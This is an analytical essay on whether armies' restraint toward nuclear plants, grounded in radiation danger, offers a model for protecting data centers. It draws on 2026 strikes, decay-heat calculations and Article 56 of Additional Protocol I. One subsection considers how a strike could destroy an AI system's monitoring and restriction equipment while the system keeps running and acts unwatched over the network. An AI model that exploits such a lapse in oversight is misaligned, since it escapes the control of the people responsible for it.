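# Radiation danger as the basis for protecting nuclear plants, and whether data centers can be protected without it

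## Why nuclear plants and data centers are compared

Governments have long treated nuclear power plants as places that armed forces should not attack. This expectation rests partly on treaties and partly on custom, and officials most often justify it by the danger that an attack will spread radioactive material over civilians and neighboring countries. No such expectation covers data centers, the buildings of networked servers on which banks, ministries and AI companies run their software, and they became regular targets in 2026. Nuclear plants are an obvious model for anyone who wants armies to spare data centers, but the obvious objection is that destroying a data center does not expose anyone to radiation.

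Two episodes show how differently nuclear plants and data centers are treated. On 17 May 2026 a drone hit an electrical generator at Barakah, the nuclear plant in Abu Dhabi. According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, nobody was hurt, radiation levels stayed normal and parts of the plant needed diesel generators only briefly. The Security Council still held an emergency meeting, where Pakistan's delegate called the inviolability of civilian nuclear sites "a well-established international norm". Russia's delegate agreed that no state may target peaceful nuclear facilities, and added that the United States and Israel had done so in Iran in June 2025. By the end of the month nearly eighty states, including Ukraine, and the European Union had signed the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement The attack on the Barakah Nuclear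 Plant* (2026).

On 2 December, Russia's defense ministry announced that its drones had hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro because the Ukrainian army used it to process intelligence and satellite images (CNews, *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ*, 2026). Ukrainian drones had struck sites of the Russian technology group Yandex in October. Two governments that had condemned attacks on reactors in May were hitting each other's data centers by the autumn. In *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, Doug Madory, who directs internet analysis at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centers became common.

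The contrast is sharper in states' statements than in their actions. According to UN Geneva (2026), a strike on 18 March destroyed a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr in Iran. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since early in the war. But nobody in the Council argued that a working reactor was a fair target.

### What the two kinds of site do

A nuclear power plant generates electricity using heat from splitting uranium atoms. When operators shut a reactor down, the splitting stops but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so pumps must keep moving coolant past it. The pumps need power, which is why a generator outside the inner fence matters. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, told the Council that Barakah holds thousands of kilograms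 of nuclear material and that a direct hit could release a substantial amount of radioactivity.

UN documents use the term "nuclear facilities", which covers research reactors and enrichment plants as well as power plants. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Neither they nor research reactors generate electricity. Fordow and Natanz, which the United States and Israel struck in June 2025, are enrichment sites, and countries usually attack such sites to stop a weapons program.

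A data center holds servers, storage and network equipment, along with power supply and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes Yandex's site in the Kaluga region as a campus of 1.4 million square feet. The site draws 63 megawatts. A general cloud facility rents computing to many customers at once, such as banks, game studios and tax offices. Because customers rent a service and not a particular machine, the operator can often run their work somewhere else. After Iranian drones hit its sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, advised customers to move to data centers outside the region.

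An AI data center is used mainly to train or run AI models. It has specialized processors that do many calculations in parallel, and fast links that let thousands of them work on one training run. That makes the hardware harder to do without. A company can copy the saved state of a training run to another continent in hours or days, but it can continue the run only if it has a second, idle cluster of similar size. Many operators both run AI hardware and store customer data. The Yandex site at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, and the October attacks on Yandex's sites also permanently destroyed 2.84% of the affected customer data.

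A reactor's owner wants its electricity and wants to avoid an accident. An enemy might want to cut the power or frighten a population with the prospect of a leak; the American delegate accused Iran of looking for a way to turn a nuclear plant into a weapon. Unlike a data center, a reactor also concerns people with no stake in the war. They may not like its owner, but they want it left intact because wind could carry radiation to them.

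The motives for attacking data centers are more varied than those for attacking nuclear plants. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the British defense institute RUSI, suggests three for the Gulf strikes: to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, to disrupt or probe military computing, and to stop payments and banking so that ordinary people would feel the war. Armies do use data centers. Ukraine's battlefield management system runs on a public cloud, and AWS hosts Maven, an American military targeting and intelligence system. AI is another motive. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the strikes on Yandex appeared to target Moscow's hopes of building its own AI. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have rival states deter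 a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

The case for protecting data centers starts from the fact that civilians and soldiers share the machines, so a strike on the army's software can also take down a bank. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, expects that defense planners will have to think about protecting the largest data center campuses if a significant share of economic activity comes to depend on a few dozen of them. That dependence would give owners a reason to defend their campuses, but it is not obvious why it would stop an enemy from attacking them.

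### Norms, rules and grounds

A non-attack norm is a shared expectation, written or not, that nobody will attack a certain kind of site, so anyone who does must justify or deny the attack. A treaty rule is a narrower obligation that ratifying states owe one another under the terms of the text, including any exceptions. For nuclear plants, the central text is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits attacks that may release "dangerous forces" and so cause severe losses among civilians.

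The two can come apart, and a quarrel at the IAEA shows how. In 2025 Iran and a group of co-sponsors drafted a resolution to prohibit all attacks on nuclear facilities under the agency's safeguards, the inspections by which it checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The United States answered with an unofficial paper. According to a co-sponsor's statement, which Iran Watch reproduces, the paper held that the IAEA's Statute does not prohibit strikes on nuclear installations. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) takes the opposite view, that existing UN and IAEA resolutions already make any such attack a breach of international law. Yet in May the American delegate asked the Council what responsible and sane nation would send drones into an active nuclear power plant. A government can deny that a particular document binds it and still treat the act as one that no decent state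 commits. (It helped, of course, that the accused was Iran.)

The ground of a norm is the reason for protecting the site, as distinct from the rule itself. In its March 2026 statement, the IAEA (2026) gave both. The rule was that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place, and the ground was that such attacks could cause radioactive releases with grave consequences inside and outside the state attacked.

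The reason for protecting nuclear plants determines things the norm itself leaves open, such as which sites it covers. If the reason is the danger of radiological release (the escape of radioactive material into air, water or soil), then the norm covers a fuelled reactor and whatever keeps it cool, including the diesel generators, but barely applies to a reactor that has never held fuel. If the reason is that states have a right to peaceful nuclear energy under inspection, the norm covers an empty reactor as much as a working one, and it covers enrichment plants too.

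The reason for protecting a nuclear plant also determines when protection ends. If the plant is protected because an attack could release radiation, protection ends once the dangerous material is gone, and the owner's intentions hardly matter. If it is protected because its use is peaceful, protection ends when the owner starts making weapons, however much radioactive material is still inside. An attacker who wants to justify a strike will therefore argue about different facts in each case.

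Nuclear plants and data centers also differ in who objects to a breach. A radioactive release crosses borders, so neighboring countries have their own reason to complain. In his June statement to the agency's board (IAEA 2026), Grossi said he had traveled to the Gulf after the Barakah strike and met the leaders of Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia as well as those of the Emirates. Colombia, on the other side of the world, warned the Council of consequences "transboundary in nature". When a data center burns, the people with reason to complain are its owner, its customers and whoever depends on those customers. Some of them live abroad, but not necessarily near the data center, and a neighboring government may not know that any live in its country.

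### The law of war in brief

The law of war prohibits deliberate attacks on civilian objects, which are all objects that are not military objectives. An object is a military objective if it effectively contributes to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

A dual-use object serves civilians and armed forces at the same time. The law has no separate category for it, so it counts as a military objective if its military use meets the legal test, even though civilians also use it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies this rule to data centers and finds that the difficulty is determining whether destroying one would bring a definite military advantage.

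Proportionality then forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Jarnecki and Sylvia state the test more strictly, requiring the military benefit to exceed the civilian harm. The treaty's term, "excessive", gives commanders more discretion.

Special protection is legal protection given to a named class of objects in addition to the protection every civilian object has. Nuclear power plants and hospitals have it.

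Attacking a data center that serves only civilians is already unlawful, because it is a civilian object. The open question is whether to protect a data center where an army rents space alongside civilian clients, or where an enemy thinks it might. An attacker can seldom be sure whether an army is using a particular data center, because cloud companies do not publish lists of clients or say where each client's work runs. A useful non-attack norm would protect these data centers whether or not an army uses them.

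Nothing in the Russian announcements points to such a norm. The ministry justified the Dnipro strike by citing military use, and CNews lists the same kind of reason for several earlier strikes in Kyiv. The ministry evidently thinks it owes an explanation, but only the kind it would owe for striking a warehouse. It gave a similar one that night for two logistics centers. Discussion of the Barakah nuclear plant, by contrast, was about a prohibition without exception.

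### The argument to be tested

Put as three premises and a conclusion, the objection to borrowing the nuclear model runs as follows.

1. The protection of nuclear plants rests mainly on the danger that an attack poses to civilians and neighboring states.
2. Data centers carry no comparable danger.
3. A protective norm needs such a danger, or another ground as strong.

Therefore a norm against attacking data centers needs another ground.

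Strictly, the conclusion needs only the argument's claims about data centers and about norms in general. The claim about nuclear plants rules out a simpler case for protecting data centers. If states protect reactors mainly because reactors are peaceful, or because economies depend on them, advocates could apply the same reason to data centers without appealing to radiation. The conclusion still allows for a norm protecting data centers, but its supporters need to find another basis for it. The best-supported candidates are economic dependence and strategic stability, the interest that rival states have in avoiding moves that push them toward war.

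The claim that nuclear protection rests mainly on radiation would be weakened if states condemned a strike on an empty reactor, where no release is possible, as firmly as one on a running plant, or if they gave other reasons for protection and acted on them. Some already give other reasons. On 17 September 2026 fifteen states, including Brazil, China, Iran, Russia and South Africa, declared that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and Tabnak's *۱۵ کشور درکنفرانس آژانس بر ممنوعیت هرگونه حمله یا تهدید به تأسیسات* (2026) printed the text. Radioactive release appears in the fifth of its eight points, after the right to peaceful nuclear energy and the credibility of the safeguards system. Iran had an interest in that order, since the sites it lost in June 2025 were not power plants. An attack on a reactor would not count against the claim, because it would show that the norm is weak, and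 a weak norm may still rest on radiation.

Whether data centers carry a comparable danger depends on what counts as danger. Here it means collateral hazard, the harm an attack does to people and places beyond the site, whether or not the attacker intends it. Fire and smoke from a data center reach some distance, but most of the harm comes from the loss of services, such as payments, and not from the blast. A strike that killed people far away by cutting off hospitals or emergency lines would be serious evidence against the premise that data centers lack a comparable danger, as would a lasting outage across several countries. The premise is plausible because services can have copies elsewhere, while a town downwind of a damaged reactor has no such backup. When a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost in September, only about one client in twenty was affected,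 because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Madory cautions that many cloud customers skip the backup because it takes money and effort, so a real strike can do much more harm than it would if they had one.

The premise about what norms need is the hardest to test because of the words "as strong". If any reason that sustains a lasting norm counts as strong, the premise is true by definition. Testing it requires a measure of strength that does not depend on whether the norm lasted. Three such measures are how badly an attack hurts people outside the site, whether the harm can be undone, and whether states outside the war have their own reason to object. A norm that scored low on all three and still lasted would refute the premise.

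A norm protecting data centers would most likely come from reciprocity, with each side sparing the other's sites to keep its own. Steven Hendrix, an attorney and former American diplomat, wrote in the Diplomatic Courier that reciprocity, not goodwill, sustains the law of armed conflict. If he is right, the norm might need only two sides that both have data centers to lose. Russia and Ukraine both had them in 2026, but so far that has not restrained either side.

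## What an attack can release from a reactor and from a data center

Whether a data center poses a danger comparable to a reactor's depends on what an attack could release from each. A reactor that has run for a year holds a large stock of radioactive material, and an attacker can release some of it into the air without hitting the reactor.

### From a strike to a plume

Zeith and Giorgou, in *Dangerous forces*, describe several ways in which fighting can cause a release. A shell can hit the reactor or a store of used fuel. Fighting can cut off the plant's water or electricity. The plant can also lose its operators, because they have died, cannot cross a front line or make mistakes under strain. (Both are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, the organization that promotes the law of war.)

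Cutting off a plant's electricity can also be dangerous. If a strike brings down the power lines to the plant, operators shut the reactor down by pushing neutron-absorbing rods into the core, which stops the splitting within seconds. Diesel generators then run the cooling pumps. If another strike destroys the generators, or the diesel runs out, batteries keep the instruments and some valves working for a few hours. After that, most reactors have no reliable way to remove heat from the core.

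The heat comes from fission products, the lighter atoms that splitting uranium leaves behind. Most of them are unstable, and they go on decaying whatever the operators do. Gupta and Forget (2026), in *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC*, put this decay heat at 6 to 7% of a reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. It drops fast at first and then slowly. For a quick estimate engineers use the Borst-Wheeler function, which appears in Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025) in this form:

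$$P(t) = 0.066\,P_0\left[t^{-0.2} - (T+t)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $P_0$ is the power before shutdown, $T$ is how long the reactor had been running and $t$ is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. Take the 3,000-megawatt reactor after a year's operation and one day off:

- $T$ = 365 × 86,400 = 31,536,000 and $t$ = 86,400.
- $t^{-0.2}$ = 0.1030 and $(T+t)^{-0.2}$ = 0.0316, a difference of 0.0713.
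- 0.0713 × 0.066 = 0.0047, so the reactor still gives off 0.47% of its full power.
- 0.0047 × 3,000 = 14.1 megawatts.

Some versions of the formula use 0.0622 instead of 0.066, which gives 13.3 megawatts, close to the "roughly 13" that textbook examples tend to reach. This difference is smaller than the formula's own error. Hokkaido University says the formula is accurate to within 20% for the first twelve days, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* says formulas of this type usually overestimate, by up to a factor of two. With 0.066, the formula gives 32 megawatts after an hour and 7.6 after a week.

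Fourteen megawatts can boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level falls below the top of the fuel, and the metal tubes that hold the uranium heat up quickly. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at around 1,200°C and gives off hydrogen and more heat. The tubes split, and eventually the fuel melts.

The elements that vaporize easily escape first. According to the table *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, from the French nuclear safety authority ASNR, the Chernobyl core released nearly all of its xenon, about 60% of its iodine-131, 30% of its cesium-137 and 1.5% of its plutonium-239. Xenon is an inert gas and disperses, while iodine and cesium settle on fields and houses.

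Most reactors have a containment, a thick building of concrete and steel that holds in whatever escapes from the fuel. It can fail if steam raises the pressure too far or if hydrogen explodes. Operators may also vent it, accepting a small release to avoid a rupture. In an attack, the weapon that cuts off the cooling may also put a hole in the containment, a problem that accident planners rarely face.

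Outside the reactor, wind carries the gases and fine particles, and rain washes them to the ground. The fallout is patchy, and a village a hundred kilometers away may get more of it than one next to the plant.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

No attack on a reactor has yet caused a large release of radioactive material, so measurements of such releases come from two accidents, which resemble different kinds of attack. At Chernobyl in 1986, a power surge during a test blew apart a running reactor, which is closer to what a direct hit from a heavy weapon might do. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling, and three cores melted.

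The table's data come from the ASNR comparison and, for Chernobyl, from *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a report by UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion decays per second.

| | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 released to air (half-life 8 days) | about 1,760 PBq | about 120 PBq |
| Cesium-137 released to air (half-life 30 years) | about 85 PBq | about 10 PBq |
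| Share of the cores' cesium-137 | about 30% | about 1.3% |
| People who left their homes | 115,000 in 1986, a further 220,000 later | about 118,000, including 30,000 who left voluntarily |

The iodine figure for Fukushima is uncertain. UNSCEAR's range in 2013 ran from 100 to 500 PBq, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Chernobyl released radioactive material for about ten days. The Soviet authorities classed land as contaminated above 37 kilobecquerels of cesium-137 per square meter, and 150,000 square kilometers, home to more than five million people, exceeded that level. So did another 45,000 square kilometers elsewhere in Europe. Fukushima's fallout covered much less land, partly because the wind carried a large share of it over the Pacific. Greenpeace, quoting the IAEA, gives an average of 100 kilobecquerels of cesium-137 per square meter across Fukushima Prefecture, and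 1,000 to 10,000 kilobecquerels of radioactive cesium per square meter northwest of the plant. The prefecture is less than a tenth the size of the area Chernobyl contaminated.

Containment also helped limit the release at Fukushima. If the 10 PBq released was 1.3% of the cesium in the three cores, they held roughly 770 PBq, and losing 30% of that, the share that Chernobyl released, would have put about 230 PBq into the air. This crude calculation suggests how much worse a strike that opened the containments could be. Vassileva (2024) adds in *Dirty Warfare?* that countries often build several reactors on one site and a military attack could release the contents of more than one.

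The health effects are smaller than many people assume. Of the 134 Chernobyl workers with acute radiation sickness, 28 died of it. Radiation also caused a large share of the 19,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or teenagers at the time of the accident. But UNSCEAR puts the average extra dose in the contaminated areas over twenty years at roughly that of one hospital CT scan. At Fukushima, the UN Information Service (2021) reported no adverse health effects among residents that scientists could directly attribute to radiation. An ordinary industrial fire could cause more deaths than Fukushima's radiation, but a radioactive release differs in how many people must move and for how long.

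Those health figures also depend on what governments did afterwards. Poland handed out iodine quickly, and other European countries took fresh milk off the market, which kept thyroid doses negligible. Soviet advice came late, and children drank contaminated milk. About 530,000 people worked on the recovery at Chernobyl over the following years. A country at war might not manage an evacuation, let alone a cleanup on that scale, so the peacetime record probably understates the harm the same release would cause after an attack.

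### Spent fuel and other nuclear sites

Fuel stays hot after it leaves the core, so operators keep it under water for years, usually in pools at the same site. At many plants the pool is outside the containment. Old fuel needs far less cooling than a reactor that has just stopped. After ten years a tonne of fuel gives off about one kilowatt, so 500 tonnes would boil off about 19 tonnes of water a day. A pool typically holds a thousand tonnes of water or more, so operators would have weeks to bring in hoses.

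A spent fuel pool is dangerous because it can hold the cesium from several reactor cores, and about four-fifths of the cesium-137 remains after ten years. The iodine-131 is gone within months, so a release from the pool would threaten thyroids much less than Chernobyl did, but the cesium could contaminate land for just as long. A serious release could happen if an explosion cracked and drained the pool soon after operators had moved in fuel from the reactor, because the hottest fuel tubes can then catch fire in the air. Once fuel has cooled for several years, many operators move it to dry casks, which need no pumps or water, and an attacker would have to break them open one at a time.

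Enrichment plants pose mainly a chemical danger. They work with uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. Based on atomic weights, a tonne of uranium hexafluoride can produce up to about 230 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride. In 1986 an overfilled cylinder burst at a uranium plant in Oklahoma and killed a worker. The uranium is only weakly radioactive and contains almost none of the fission products that make a reactor core so dangerous.

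A reactor that has never held fuel has no radioactive material to release, though bombing it may still kill the people building it. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (Mayhew, 2025) lists reactors that were targeted between the 1980s and 2007. They were all unfinished or not operating, so they are little evidence of what would happen if a working reactor were bombed.

The ranking below runs from most to least dangerous. The times and distances are rough estimates for a serious attack. A minor hit may release nothing.

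| Site | What could escape | Time before it escapes | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactor | Iodine, cesium and other fission products | Hours, or at once after a direct hit | Hundreds of kilometers |
| Reactor shut down for months or years | Cesium, almost no iodine | Days or longer | Tens to hundreds of kilometers |
| Spent fuel pool | Cesium, sometimes from several cores | Weeks, or hours if the pool drains | Tens to hundreds of kilometers |
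| Enrichment plant | Hydrogen fluoride, some uranium | Minutes | Up to a few kilometers |
| Reactor not yet fuelled | Nothing radioactive | None | The site itself |

It is debatable whether shut-down reactors or spent fuel pools are more dangerous. A reactor that stopped yesterday is almost as dangerous as one still running, but a full pool could easily be worse than a reactor that stopped three years ago and has an intact containment. Drones damaged the containment of a reactor at the Zaporizhzhia plant in April 2024. When Mayhew wrote in February 2025, all of the plant's units were shut down and no strike there had released radioactivity.

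### What burns at a data center

A data center has no radioactive fuel, but it holds a lot of energy in the diesel for its backup generators. A one-gigawatt site, about sixteen times the power of Yandex's campus in the Kaluga region, would need 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity to run for a day without the grid. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, of which a generator turns about 4 into electricity, so the operator would need to store six million liters. Burned completely, that fuel would release 60 gigawatt-hours of heat, or 216 terajoules.

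The batteries store less energy. Servers need them only for the few minutes before the generators start, and running one gigawatt of load for five minutes takes 83 megawatt-hours, or 0.3 terajoules. Some operators install far more batteries to smooth their demand on the grid. Four hours' worth would store 4 gigawatt-hours, about 14 terajoules, and burning cells can release several times their stored electrical energy. Sites with their own gas turbines generally get the gas by pipeline and store little of it.

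The 3,000-megawatt reactor produces about 6.7 terajoules of decay heat in the first week after shutdown. The data center's diesel holds about thirty times as much energy, but stored energy is a poor guide to danger. Decay heat matters because it can break the fuel open and release cesium. The diesel contains no radioactive material, and its fire ends once the fuel has burned.

It would not burn all at once either. With generators of three megawatts each, the site would have more than 300 of them, and if each had its own tank it would hold about 18,000 liters. One missile would ignite a few tanks. Diesel also burns only as fast as air can reach it, so even a fire in a very large tank lasts for hours or days and does not explode like a bomb. (A leak into a river could do more lasting damage than a fire.)

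Burning batteries are harder to deal with because an overheating cell sets off the next one, and cells can reignite days later. They also release flammable vapors and hydrogen fluoride, the same gas that a leaking uranium cylinder gives off. Burning cables, plastics and circuit boards add soot and acid gases. Firefighters' water washes metals, fluorides, coolant and diesel into drains unless the site has basins to catch it. People downwind may have to stay indoors for a day or two, and a town downstream may have to shut its water intake for longer.

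Accidental fires give some idea of how much harm an attack on a data center could do. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centers in Strasbourg and damaged another, but nobody was hurt. In September 2025 lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon and burned for most of a day, injuring one worker. These fires are an imperfect guide to an attack on a gigawatt data center, because both sites were far smaller and no explosives were involved.

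A fuel depot gives a better upper bound on what an attack on a data center could release. In 2005, explosions and a fire at the Buncefield depot north of London, which burned for several days, injured 43 people and forced about 2,000 to evacuate, but killed nobody. Buncefield held petrol, which explodes far more readily than diesel. Zeith and Giorgou note that the Red Cross recommends extending the protection of nuclear plants to chemical plants and refineries. A large data center is less hazardous than these sites and closer to a big warehouse with its own fuel supply. A data center beside a reactor is an exception, because a missile aimed at one can hit the other.

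### Four features of radiological harm

Radiation is a worse danger than smoke, but that comparison is not very precise. Radiological harm has four features that are easily confused, and a site can present some of them without the others.

Radiation from a reactor harms third parties, people who have nothing to do with the site or the war. Around Chernobyl these were farmers and their children. A data center fire also affects third parties, but to a lesser extent, because its physical effects are limited to people living within a few kilometers. Customers who lose a service are third parties too.

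Radioactive material from a reactor can cross borders. UNSCEAR reports that instruments could measure traces from Chernobyl in nearly every country of the northern hemisphere, and parts of Europe outside the Soviet Union had enough cesium on the ground to meet the Soviet definition of contaminated land. Smoke from a data center can cross a border only if the site is close to one. The loss of a data center's services can affect users in any number of countries, which is a reason to consider economic dependence separately.

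Radioactive contamination from a reactor can last for decades. Land contaminated by the Chernobyl accident made up 23% of Belarus in 1986 and 16% in 2016, and scientists expect 10% in 2046. No physical release from a data center compares with this. Diesel in groundwater may take years to clean up, but it affects hectares rather than provinces. An attack can also destroy data permanently, as happened to some Yandex customers, but this harms the owners of the data and leaves the surrounding land usable.

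After a strike cuts off a reactor's cooling, the fuel can melt without anyone making another decision, and the attacker cannot call off the meltdown. The same is true of a fire in a data center, or in almost anything else that burns, because a fire started by a missile spreads without further help.

Of the four, a data center fully shares only the one that least distinguishes it from other targets. Apart from lost services, the effects of an attack on it lack the reach and duration that give a neighboring government its own reason to object. The claim that data centers carry no comparable danger holds up well for the physical effects of a strike. It would be wrong only if a site held something much more toxic than the equipment described here, which operators have no obvious reason to keep.

 

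### Whether a dangerous AI system adds a hazard

Some people would object that the most dangerous thing in an AI data center is the software, because a sufficiently capable AI system might help a small group make a pathogen, or might carry out cyberattacks that its owners could not stop. Even if they are right, it still matters how an attack on the building could release that danger.

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until processors run it. When a strike cuts the power, the computation stops. Any copies on burned drives are lost, and copies elsewhere remain as dangerous as before. Unlike a model, a reactor needs cooling after shutdown, because operators can't stop its fission products from decaying and producing heat.

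A strike could still make a model less secure. If guards fled a damaged building, someone could steal the model from drives that were still intact. The thief would probably also need the encryption keys, since operators normally encrypt stored files, and a drone strike, unlike a ground raid, puts nobody inside to look for them. The owner might also hurriedly restore a backup at a site with weaker security. In either case, the model would cause harm only if someone later ran it and misused it or lost control of it.

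The closest parallel to a breached containment would be a strike that destroyed the equipment used to monitor and restrict an AI system but left the system running. It could then act over the network with nobody watching. The servers, their power, their cooling and an outside connection would all have to survive the strike, and the system would have to be inclined to exploit the lack of monitoring. This is conceivable after a small or badly aimed strike. It becomes less likely as the attacker destroys more of the site, whereas heavier damage to a reactor generally makes a release more likely.

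Fear of a reactor's contents gives an enemy reason to leave the building intact, but a government that fears what a rival's AI system will do when it runs has reason to destroy the data center. MAIM's threat of sabotage depends on that fear.

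## How the law of war ties the protection of nuclear plants to radiation

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed wartime rules on nuclear power plants, so its wording is a good test of whether radiation is the main ground for protecting them. *Additional Protocol (I) to the Geneva Conventions, 1977* (1977), available in full on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, bars armed forces from attacking "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations", even when these are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. The rest of the article covers exceptions, neighboring targets, reprisals, air defenses and an identifying sign of three orange circles. The protection does not depend on whether the plant serves peaceful ends, whether the IAEA inspects it or how many homes it supplies with power.

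### A list with three entries

Dykes show most clearly that Article 56 protects installations because of the hazard that damaging them would create for people. A dyke generates no electricity, and it resembles a reactor only in that breaking it can kill people far away. Some dams generate electricity, but Article 56 also protects those that only store water. For a nuclear plant, the hazard is radiation.

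The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prepared the draft Protocol for the diplomatic conference that negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977. The commentary in the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) describes a split among the government experts it had consulted. Many wanted absolute and automatic immunity for all works containing dangerous forces. Others thought this completely impracticable because some of the works would serve the war effort. The compromise was to make the immunity absolute but limit it to a short, exhaustive list of works.

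That bargain probably explains why refineries and chemical works are not on the list. They can poison a town, but they also make fuel and explosives, so a ban on attacking them would have hampered armies far more than a ban on breaching dykes. In its commentary on the draft's precautions article, the ICRC named fuel tanks and ammunition stores as other targets whose nature can add to the danger for civilians, and left commanders to weigh that danger under proportionality. Some delegations at the conference wanted to add oil installations to the list, but did not succeed.

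The conference also narrowed the nuclear entry from "nuclear generating stations" in the draft to "nuclear electrical generating stations" in the final text. The new wording leaves out reactors that make only plutonium or medical isotopes, however much cesium they hold. A site had to be dangerous to be considered for the list, but governments also considered how much the ban would hinder their own armies.

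### The release condition

The 1973 draft forbade attacks on the listed works whether or not they risked releasing dangerous forces, so a nuclear generating station would have been immune even with no fuel in it. The conference replaced this with a ban that applies only if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The change was partly a concession to governments that wanted some freedom to attack. But the negotiators could have written that concession in many ways, and they chose one that lifts the ban when there is no danger of a serious release. This is the best evidence in the treaty that nuclear plants are protected mainly because of the danger of radiation.

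Zeith and Giorgou, the ICRC lawyers, argue that because an attack is unlawful if it *may* cause a release with severe losses, the attacker must establish that it cannot. The attacker has to consider the weapon, the state of the plant, its staffing, its outside power supply and how many people live nearby. In their view, an army that can't find these things out should not attack. They also count deaths that come years later, from cancer or contaminated food, as losses.

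Suppose a general expects that destroying a command post inside a nuclear plant would shorten the war by a month, and puts the chance of a catastrophic release of radiation at one in fifty. Proportionality would let him weigh the shorter war against that risk, and some lawyers might approve the attack. But Article 56 forbids it, however great the military advantage, unless one of its exceptions applies.

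The condition is weak because it counts losses "among the civilian population", which most naturally means deaths and injuries. An attacker might claim that a release like Fukushima's would not count, because scientists could not trace any illness among residents directly to the radiation. That argument would be poor, since more than two thousand people in Fukushima Prefecture died from the hardships of evacuation and displacement, and a wartime evacuation would probably go worse. Article 55 covers contaminated land by prohibiting methods of warfare that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The damage must meet all three criteria, so a release that ruined one district's farmland might not be enough.

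### Electricity for an army

A nuclear plant loses its special protection only if it provides electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou read these terms strictly. Support is regular if it is continuous or at least frequent, and significant if it has a real effect on the operation. It is direct only if it benefits the operation itself, so power for an arms factory doesn't count, and neither does power fed into a national grid, even if the army draws on that grid. The plant also keeps its protection if the enemy could feasibly stop the supply another way, such as by disabling part of the distribution network.

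Attacking the network instead is "not without risk", as Zeith and Giorgou concede. The lines that carry a plant's output away can also bring in power for its cooling pumps, so cutting them in the wrong place can lead to a meltdown. An attacker would have to choose a transformer close to the military customer and leave the plant's own switchyard alone.

Few plants could ever meet the exception. The clearest candidate is a small reactor that an army runs for its own base, as the US Army plans to do by 2028. Oddly, Article 56 makes the exception broader for reactors than for dams. A dam loses its protection only if someone uses it for something other than its normal function, while a reactor can lose it even in normal use.

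The exception cannot apply to a plant that has stopped generating electricity. A report from Yale Law School applied Article 56 to Russian military activity at a Ukrainian plant that had produced no electricity since 2000, evidently Chernobyl, and treated it as a plant where fighting might still release radiation. As long as dangerous material remains at a closed plant, its protection under Article 56 is harder to lose than a working plant's. If states protected plants for their electricity, closed plants would be the first to lose protection.

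Even when the exception applies, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release, and the attack must still be proportionate. Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine a proportionate attack that spread radioactive contamination. The threshold for criminal punishment is higher. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, an attack on a listed work is a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has no separate crime for such attacks.

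### States outside Article 56

Article 56 binds only states that have joined Protocol I, and only in international armed conflicts. According to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the protocol had 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. So Article 56 did not bind the United States, Iran or Israel in their June 2025 war. Pakistan has not accepted the treaty rule either, although its delegate told the Security Council that the inviolability of civilian nuclear sites was well established.

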